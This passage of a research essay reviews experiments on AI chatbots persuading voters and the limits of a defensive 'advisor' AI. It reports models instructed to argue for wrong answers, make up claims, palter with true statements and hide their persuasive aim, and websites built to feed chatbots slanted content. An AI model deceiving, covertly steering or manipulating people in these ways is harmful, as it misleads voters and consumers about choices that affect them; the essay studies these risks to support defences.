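Some of the remaining effect may come from the few false claims that were left. But the model made only about twelve checkable claims per conversation, so at that rate it averaged less than one false claim per conversation. Accurate claims seem to account for most of the effect. The first two studies also support this, because belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims.

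Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression. Suppose the campaign's chatbot tells the voter that the county borrowed money for a bridge ten years ago, that the bridge cost 40% more than planned, and that homeowners paid for it through a higher property tax. All of this could be true, and she might conclude that Measure 12 will raise her tax. A fact-checker checking each sentence separately would find nothing wrong. An advisor would have to notice that the chatbot left out the clause about the fee.

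Software that looks for manipulative tactics, as Davidson proposed, might not catch this either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, money or health, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. A detector could therefore flag many tactics that do little harm and miss a conversation that misleads someone without using such tactics.

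### What people would say in public

Costello and colleagues did find a clear advantage for the truth in what people were willing to share. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After the misleading conversations, willingness to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and it did not clearly change with Gemini.

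Nobody published these posts, so they measure intentions. The gap between belief and sharing is still large, and it appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction. People may worry about their reputation if they share something that turns out to be false. If so, false beliefs that an AI spreads privately might spread less from person to person than accurate ones. But this caution does little to protect a person's vote, because the ballot is secret.

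### Candidates and accuracy

Another difficulty in elections is that one side's chatbot can be less accurate than the other's. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the team told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge people's views. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate and had a bigger effect on those who didn't.

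The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports shifts of about ten points in the Canadian experiment (1,530 participants) and the Polish one (2,118 participants). Petrova (2025) noted in *AI can change political opinions* that about a third of the effect remained weeks later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so these effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

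In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the research. In the United States, the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive, but this does not establish a truth advantage. The chatbots argued for different candidates and had to win over different voters, and Lin and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of each candidate's chatbot, so the gap could have many causes. Researchers also cannot score a vote for a candidate as right or wrong.

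Because the chatbots were not equally accurate, a truth constraint would affect one side more than the other. Both sides' chatbots were told to rely on facts, but the right-wing ones still made more errors. An advisor that corrected every false claim would have corrected them more often, and their supporters might have decided that the advisor was biased, which would make it less useful to them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to persuade people to accept the consensus among academic economists on questions those people had got wrong. It was less persuasive when they thought it had a political bias.

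### Truth and lies in a paid quiz

Questions with known answers give a better test of the truth advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online for an experiment using a quiz of ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, optical illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

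| Quiz takers in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| With Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| With a person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| With Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| With a person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered it more when arguing for the wrong one. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Most of this gap comes from what people would have chosen anyway, not from truth being more persuasive, because people on their own chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. Comparing changes in accuracy is better but still not quite fair, because accuracy could rise by only 29.8 points but fall by 70.2, which gave the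 deceptive persuader more room to change answers.

Measured by odds, a truthful Claude influenced quiz takers' answers about as much as a deceptive one. Quiz takers alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 4.7 with the truthful Claude and about 1.2 with the deceptive one. The truthful persuader therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.0, and the deceptive one divided them by 1.9. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and some different questions, the factors were 1.7 for truth and 2.2 for deception. The truth doesn't seem to have had much of an advantage in either experiment.

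Claude's style may have mattered as much as its arguments. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders. It also used more words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which a persuader can use whether or not it is right. Agreement was higher in conversations with more of these words, and their use was the only feature of style that helped to explain Claude's lead when the researchers analysed all the features together. But the researchers did not vary the wording experimentally, so something else that goes along with these words could have made Claude convincing.

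As the quiz went on, quiz takers' agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After people had confidently kept a right answer against Claude's advice, their agreement with it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human. This suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI after they catch it giving wrong advice.

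### An assistant that is always wrong

People may not learn much from an AI's mistakes until someone confirms that they were mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments). On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question whose answer the participant was unsure of, and the assistant always argued against the participant's answer.

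When participants learned the right answer after each question, their trust depended partly on the assistant's record. On the fifth question, an assistant that had been right on the first four persuaded 95% of them, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. When participants never learned the right answers, the two assistants persuaded nearly equal shares, 90% and 89%.

The third experiment gave participants a stronger reason to resist by making the last question the one they had answered correctly with most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it. Without feedback, the assistant still talked 38% of people out of the right answer if it had been right earlier and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, it talked 67% out of the right answer if it had been right earlier and 21% if it had been wrong.

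Political questions usually resemble the version without feedback. If the voter believes a false claim from the chatbot about Measure 12, she may not discover the mistake until the next tax bill, and she may never discover mistakes about less visible effects. An advisor could supply the missing feedback, but she would have to decide whether to trust it, whereas participants had no reason to doubt the researchers' answer key. Even participants who got feedback were unsure why an assistant was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it was making honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them.

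The experiments did find a truth advantage when people already felt sure of their answers. Across all four, when someone started with 50% confidence in their own answer, the assistant was about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them of the truth than of a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right resisted persuasion. However, only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People are also more likely to consult an AI about things they aren't sure of, where the advantage nearly disappears.

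The participants had no money at stake, most were students, and the questions had little to do with their politics. People who care deeply about an issue might resist a wrong assistant more strongly, but they might also welcome one that agreed with them.

### Evidence and apparent evidence

An optimistic reading of these experiments is that people change their minds when they hear reasons. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that bots that offered facts about politics were more persuasive than bots that told good stories. In the experiments on wrong assistants, conversation did better than a hint that only gave the answer, and the truth advantage among confident people appeared only in conversation. If people respond to evidence, and true claims have more of it, better AI should help the truth.

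People respond to what looks like evidence. An invented study with a date and a percentage looks the same in a chat window as a real one. In a conversation of a few minutes, most people can't check either, so they judge by how specific, plentiful and confident the claims are. This explains why Costello and colleagues' models raised and lowered belief by similar amounts, and why Claude's effects in the quiz were nearly equal. It also explains why people who were confidently right held out better than people who were unsure, since they had some knowledge to compare with the AI's claims.

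The pessimistic reading fits the average effects better. It means that the truth helps only when people have some way to recognise it, not that they ignore it. Verified quotes made this possible in Khan and colleagues' debates, as did people's own knowledge in the quiz and, in part, the researchers' word in the conspiracy experiments. Without similar support, such as the clause about the fee, the voter can't tell an advisor's true claim from the chatbot's false one.

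An advisor might be worth having even without a truth advantage. Suppose a false case moves a voter 12 points, a true case moves her 12 points the other way, and the two effects add together. An honest advisor would then bring her back to where she started, which is better than leaving her misled. These experiments can't show whether the effects add together, because no participant heard the two sides answer each other.

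## Volume, speed and unequal resources

In the debates that Khan and colleagues showed to people, both sides ran on the same model, and neither could write more than 150 words a round. A campaign's chatbot doesn't have these restrictions. It can write as much as the voter will read, and it may run on a better model than the voter's advisor. Experiments with tens of thousands of people suggest that a chatbot's persuasiveness is strongly related to how much it says.

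### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. AI models then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and scored each for accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of the claims, and their scores agreed closely with the models' (a correlation of 0.84).

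Two features that people often worry about made only a modest difference. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a persuasion effect 1.6 points larger, and giving the model personal information about the listener added 0.4 points. Later training and instructions could matter more.

| Change tested by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 | Persuasion effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
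|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (two open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points (average across models) | −16 points (GPT-4o from March 2025) |

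Khan and colleagues used a selection method similar to the one in the first row, but their debaters' arguments were chosen to appeal to an AI judge. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to what a campaign would do. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most.

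The instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It also led models to make more checkable claims. GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimated that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness among all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for general use.

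### The cost in accuracy

Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. This may be because the models ran out of true claims before they ran out of space.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that if a campaign combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, its chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation for an advisor to correct, instead of about one.

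False claims don't seem to make such a chatbot more persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots that made more false claims also persuaded no better than others that made the same total number of claims. An honest advisor therefore loses little persuasive power by sticking to the truth. But if developers train the advisor to persuade, it may become less accurate too. To prevent this, they would have to reward it for being right, which is harder to measure than whether a voter changed her mind.

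### Faster than any human

A human opponent is unlikely to keep up with a chatbot like this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament, and four of them were world champions. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes.

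The team then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the same experiment, the team limited some of the AI models to writing roughly as much and as fast as a human debater.

| Persuader in the tests by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
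|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |

The table compares each group with the AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6-point gap comes from a combined analysis of three experiments. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, which suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could say and how quickly. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

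The restriction also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think that claim density explains much of the AI's lead, but it can't explain all of it. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made about five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better.

AI also did much better than human persuaders when people were asked to give away money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

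Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when it was inaccurate more often (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A voter therefore can't be expected to notice which of the chatbot's claims she should ask her advisor about.

### A conversation with 25 claims

If volume persuades, a fair match needs an advisor that can answer as many claims as necessary and a voter who is willing to read the answers. Suppose the campaign's chatbot makes 25 claims about Measure 12 and 40% of them are false, which is close to GPT-4o's rate when told to use facts. Suppose also that the advisor needs 60 words for each rebuttal, enough to explain the mistake and quote a clause. Rebutting every false claim takes

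$$25\times 0.4\times 60=600\ \text{words},$$

or two and a half minutes if the voter reads 240 words a minute.

The chatbot needs more words to make its case than the advisor needs to reply. In the experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 averaged 1,226 words and 26 claims per conversation, or about 47 words per claim. At that rate, 25 claims take nearly 1,200 words. The advisor can reply in half as many words because it doesn't have to rebut the true claims.

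This advantage depends on short rebuttals. Rebutting the claim about property tax takes only 60 words because one clause settles it. If the average rebuttal took 120 words, the advisor would have to write as much as the chatbot. A serious answer to the bankruptcy forecast could take several hundred. An advisor limited to 150 words, like a debater in one of Khan and colleagues' rounds, could rebut only two of the ten false claims, even at 60 words each.

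The chatbot can also reply. If it meets each rebuttal with $m$ new claims, and a share $f$ of them are false, each round contains $mf$ times as many false claims as the round before. With one new claim per rebuttal and $f$ at 0.4, the ten false claims lead to four more, then to one or two, and the advisor writes about 17 rebuttals in total, or 1,000 words. With three new claims per rebuttal, $mf$ is 1.2, so every round is longer than the last and the advisor never finishes. The chatbot can keep making claims for almost no money, but the voter will stop reading.

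Even if the advisor rebuts all ten false claims, the 15 true ones will still influence the voter. If all 25 claims are equally persuasive, those 15 account for 60% of the chatbot's effect. Some of that influence may be deserved, because there may be good reasons to vote against the measure. But the chatbot might have chosen true claims that give a false impression, like the one about the over-budget bridge. The advisor would have to explain what those claims leave out, which gives the voter more to read.

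The voter's patience limits the chatbot as well. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments on political issues lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations that long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A voter who gives the chatbot two minutes will read only a few of its claims, but she may not want to spend two more minutes on the advisor's answers.

### Answering only the claims that matter

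An advisor doesn't have to answer every claim. It could tell the voter that the chatbot's case depends mainly on higher property tax, show her the clause about the fee and stop there. It could also summarise the exchange or warn her about the chatbot's purpose. No experiment described so far has compared a selective rebuttal with a complete one, but there is some evidence that a short answer can work.

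The most direct evidence comes from the experiments in *Just the Facts*, in which AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. When Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, it used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the brief version and 10.9 with the full one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

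The model was much less persuasive without evidence. When the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. It used stories and emotional appeals instead, but these didn't make up for the missing facts. A short reply from an advisor should therefore keep the evidence and drop the friendly introduction. The brief version in the experiment did much the same, since it cut expressions of sympathy and shared values more than it cut evidence.

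These results seem to conflict with the finding that more claims persuade more people, but the brief version may not have cut enough claims to show an effect. It made only a third fewer claims, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. In the 2026 experiments on political issues, the restricted AI made two-thirds fewer claims and lost about 4 points of an effect of roughly 14, so it kept around 70% of its persuasiveness with a third of the claims. The first few claims seem to account for most of the persuasion, which favours an advisor that chooses them well.

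However, the AI had no opponent in any of these experiments. A brief case that persuades someone who hears no reply might not beat a long case from the other side. Participants in *Just the Facts* had also explained their reasons in advance, so the model could respond to them directly. An advisor that sees only the chatbot's 25 claims has to guess which ones the voter found convincing, or ask her.

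A warning about the chatbot's purpose can be even shorter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot had secret instructions to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim.

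An advisor would find it hard to reproduce that warning. The researchers presented the chatbot to all three groups as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy, so telling a voter only who sent it may not achieve much. When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds, the AI's effect on them did not clearly weaken. The notice that worked quoted the chatbot's real instructions, which a campaign would not willingly give to an advisor. A law could require campaigns to disclose these instructions, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the disclosure could be misleading unless someone audits it, and that people may get used to such notices and ignore them.

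A warning also gives the voter a reason to doubt everything the chatbot says, including its true claims. If she gives all 25 claims half as much weight, she is less misled about the property tax but also learns less from the claims that are true. A dishonest advisor could use the same warning against an honest campaign. Pointing to the clause is safer because the voter can check it.

### What equal access would fix

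If every voter had an advisor running on the same model as the campaign's chatbot, the advisor would no longer lose for having a weaker model, and it could check claims as fast as the chatbot made them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasive AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

Equal access to strong models matters more to the advisor than to the persuader. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024 by selecting the replies predicted to be most persuasive. A campaign could do the same without access to the best models, and so avoid the safeguards that companies build into them. The advisor has more to gain from a strong model because it has to be accurate, and larger models were more accurate among those the researchers trained in the same way.

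Even with equal access, the two sides would have unequal data. A campaign that talks to thousands of voters can record which replies change their minds and train its chatbot on them. The team behind the 2026 experiments withholds most of its transcripts partly because, combined with the results, they could help people train persuasive models. An advisor's developer needs to know which claims about Measure 12 are true, and can't learn that from a record of what voters found convincing.

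It also wouldn't give the voter more time to read. If both sides persuade by volume, she could face 50 claims instead of 25. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) notes that democratic persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Two strong models can easily supply the positions, but more text doesn't make the information more reliable or give the voter more time to consider it.

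A campaign with more money could still pay for more conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A campaign could make up for this decline by contacting voters again shortly before the election. Even an advisor that answered the first conversation perfectly would have to answer the later ones too.

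The companies that build the models would also keep their influence, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could favor one side even when both have the same access. If the chatbot and the advisor run on one company's model, they may make the same mistakes. The advisor would then be least likely to notice false claims that the chatbot makes by accident.

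## What AI advisors get right, and who consults them

Outside the laboratory, an advisor may be wrong, and the voter may not hear from it. It has to find out for itself whether Measure 12 raises the property tax, usually by searching the web, and it can help her only if she asks it or lets it read her conversations. The closest thing most voters have to a defensive advisor is a general-purpose chatbot. Several groups tested these chatbots before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

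### Errors in the answers

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned an audit that asked seven chatbots real voters' questions about candidates, policies, controversies and voting rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the results for October. At least one clear factual error appeared in 5.1% of answers, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. The chatbots did worse on questions about how to vote, where 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% had errors that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. For instance, when asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

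The chatbots varied widely around these averages. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the auditors had sent some questions through its API, a channel meant for software, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's API answers comparable to those from its website. Even if Anthropic is right, its objection doesn't explain Copilot's errors.

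Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found far more errors. It tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their answers about the election, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Its earlier study of four chatbots put the figure at nearly 36%, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May. The auditors may have asked easier questions or been stricter about what counts as a clear error. The same chatbot could also get very different results depending on the length of its answers. If 1% of its claims are false and its errors are independent, an answer with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error ($1-0.99^5$), and an answer with 50 claims has about a 39% chance ($1-0.99^{50}$).

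An advisor needs to judge particular claims correctly, and neither study measured whether it does. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and the campaign's chatbot makes 25 claims, ten of them false. On average, the advisor will flag 9.5 of the false claims and 0.75 of the true ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be right. If only one of the 25 claims is false, it will flag an average of 0.95 false claims and 1.2 true ones, so most of its warnings will be wrong. An advisor with a 5% error rate is therefore very useful against a campaign that lies often, but it would give voters bad reasons to distrust a mostly honest one.

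### Who writes the advisor's evidence

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every American county. In more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots frequently gave incorrect information, often because they had cited incorrect websites that also seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri race for the US Senate that didn't exist.

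Some websites are designed to mislead chatbots. In October, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, described him as having the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), the Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet but has published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them. The Democratic Party's campaign arm for House races denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

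The Beacon labels its pages as news articles in their source code, which software reads and most visitors never see. Campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate "may reflect who worked hardest to get into it."

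Verified quotes would not solve this problem. They helped in Khan and colleagues' debates because the hidden story settled the question. The same check on ChatGPT's citation would confirm only that the Beacon praises McCann's plan. Verifying a quote helps only when the voter already has reason to trust the text it comes from. Opponents of Measure 12 could set up a "County Water Monitor", publish an article saying the measure raises the property tax, and wait for advisors to find it. The voter would then hear the false claim from the campaign's chatbot, ask her advisor, and receive the same claim with an accurate quotation and a link. She would think two independent sources agreed, although one campaign had written both.

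This risk is greatest when a voter wants to check an opponent's attack on a candidate, which is one of the main jobs of a defensive advisor. When the midterm auditors asked about opponents' criticisms of candidates, the chatbots generally shifted towards less trustworthy sources, including websites that an independent ratings organisation had flagged.

False stories can also spread faster than the reporting that corrects them. In late October, a video clip that AI had probably altered appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot about the claim, all three repeated it. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, and the AI tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had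 been available when NewsGuard asked. An advisor that searches the web may therefore be least reliable in the last days before a vote, when fact-checkers have had little time to examine a new accusation.

The wording of a question can also lead an advisor astray. The Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which found them very fragile when prompts were imperfect. A voter who already believes the campaign may ask "How much will Measure 12 add to my property tax?", and an advisor that accepts the premise will search for a number instead of checking whether the measure raises the tax at all.

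For voting rules, developers can give a chatbot a source that everyone has reason to trust, much like the hidden story in a debate experiment. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT now includes data on deadlines, polling places and registration from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. The Washington Post found significant errors despite such partnerships. States United, a group that works on American elections, found that AI platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. These problems look fixable, because an official answer exists. The text of Measure 12 could likewise be the trusted source for the claim about property tax, if the advisor checked the county's copy before searching the web. But there is no official source for deciding whether an attack on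 a candidate is fair.

Chatbots are an imperfect source of political information, but probably no worse than search engines, the ordinary alternative. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots let false stories that suit foreign governments go unchallenged less often than search engines did. The comparison was lenient towards search, since NPR counted a failure only when the relevant links on the first page of results offered nothing but false information. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. Neither comparison included a campaign that was trying to mislead the person asking.

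### Honest AI on election fraud and breaking news

When the facts support an AI's argument, it can correct beliefs that people care about. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Each person described the fraud they believed in, and an AI fact-checked that claim. One version of the AI tailored its information to the claim, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both versions made people less confident in their claims than a control conversation did, and the two did not differ significantly. Both also worked better than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, which suggests that an advisor has to explain its verdict.

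Belief fell most among the most committed participants, who had the most room to fall because they started near the top of the scale. In the COVID-19 debates, people who were confidently wrong seldom switched to the right answer. Both findings can be true, because someone whose confidence falls from 95 to 75 still hasn't changed sides. An advisor might therefore weaken a strong false belief without changing the vote that depends on it.

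Claims about the 2020 election had been public for years, so the AI had plenty of evidence to use. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI has little evidence. One experiment, with 472 Americans, ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Another, with 1,042 Americans, ran about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy behind the event. Some talked to a Gemini model that tried to change their minds, others read a list of 15 checked facts with citations, and a control group discussed with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

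| Fall in belief in the person's own theory, in the tests by Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Trump shooting | Kirk murder |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation compared with the chat about pets | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| AI conversation compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The AI conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, had a smaller effect than those in most experiments on older theories. But they had a clearly larger effect than the list, so the AI was doing more than passing on facts. After the Trump shooting, it relied less on evidence than models do with older theories and spent more of its time urging caution while little was known, asking questions and recommending credible sources. After the Kirk murder, when more was known, its methods were closer to the usual ones.

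An advisor could use the same approach to a rumour that appears three days before the vote on Measure 12. But "There is no evidence of this yet" is an equally good reply to a false rumour and to a true one that nobody has investigated. Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue against the conspiracy, and they acknowledge that some unfolding events might involve a real one. In that case they would hope that the AI's arguments fail, at least where evidence of the conspiracy is available. That evidence may not be available in the first few days, and an advisor that always advises doubt would protect a corrupt official as well as an innocent one. To do better, the advisor would have to say how likely the rumour is and what would change its estimate.

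In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, an honest AI wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because he died after its training data ended. Including these conversations barely changed the average result, but an advisor that denies a widely reported murder will soon lose voters' trust.

The evidence for lasting protection is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment showed no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up.

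### Noticing the need for help

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for money. Even so, 32 quit the debunking conversations about the Trump shooting before the end of the study, compared with three in the chat about pets, which had about half as many people. Voters aren't paid to consult an AI advisor, and they may not realise that they have anything to ask about.

People can easily miss an AI's attempt to steer them, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows. In its experiment, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured.

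| How the system promoted sponsored books in the test by Salvi and colleagues | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
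| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score averages the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3% noticed any bias in the chatbot that was told to persuade, and 14.6% noticed it when the chatbot also hid its purpose. Those who did notice could usually say which books it had pushed, with 80.1% of their answers correct in the first case and 68.0% in the second. People seem to be fairly good at identifying the steering once they suspect it, but most don't suspect it, so an advisor that waits for the voter to become suspicious will often never act.

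The chatbot persuaded fewer people when it had to hide its purpose, but still many more than the search engine did. The label and warning reduced its success by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. But choosing a free e-book matters little, and a sponsored book may be as good as any other, so voters might be more alert to a chatbot that talks about their taxes.

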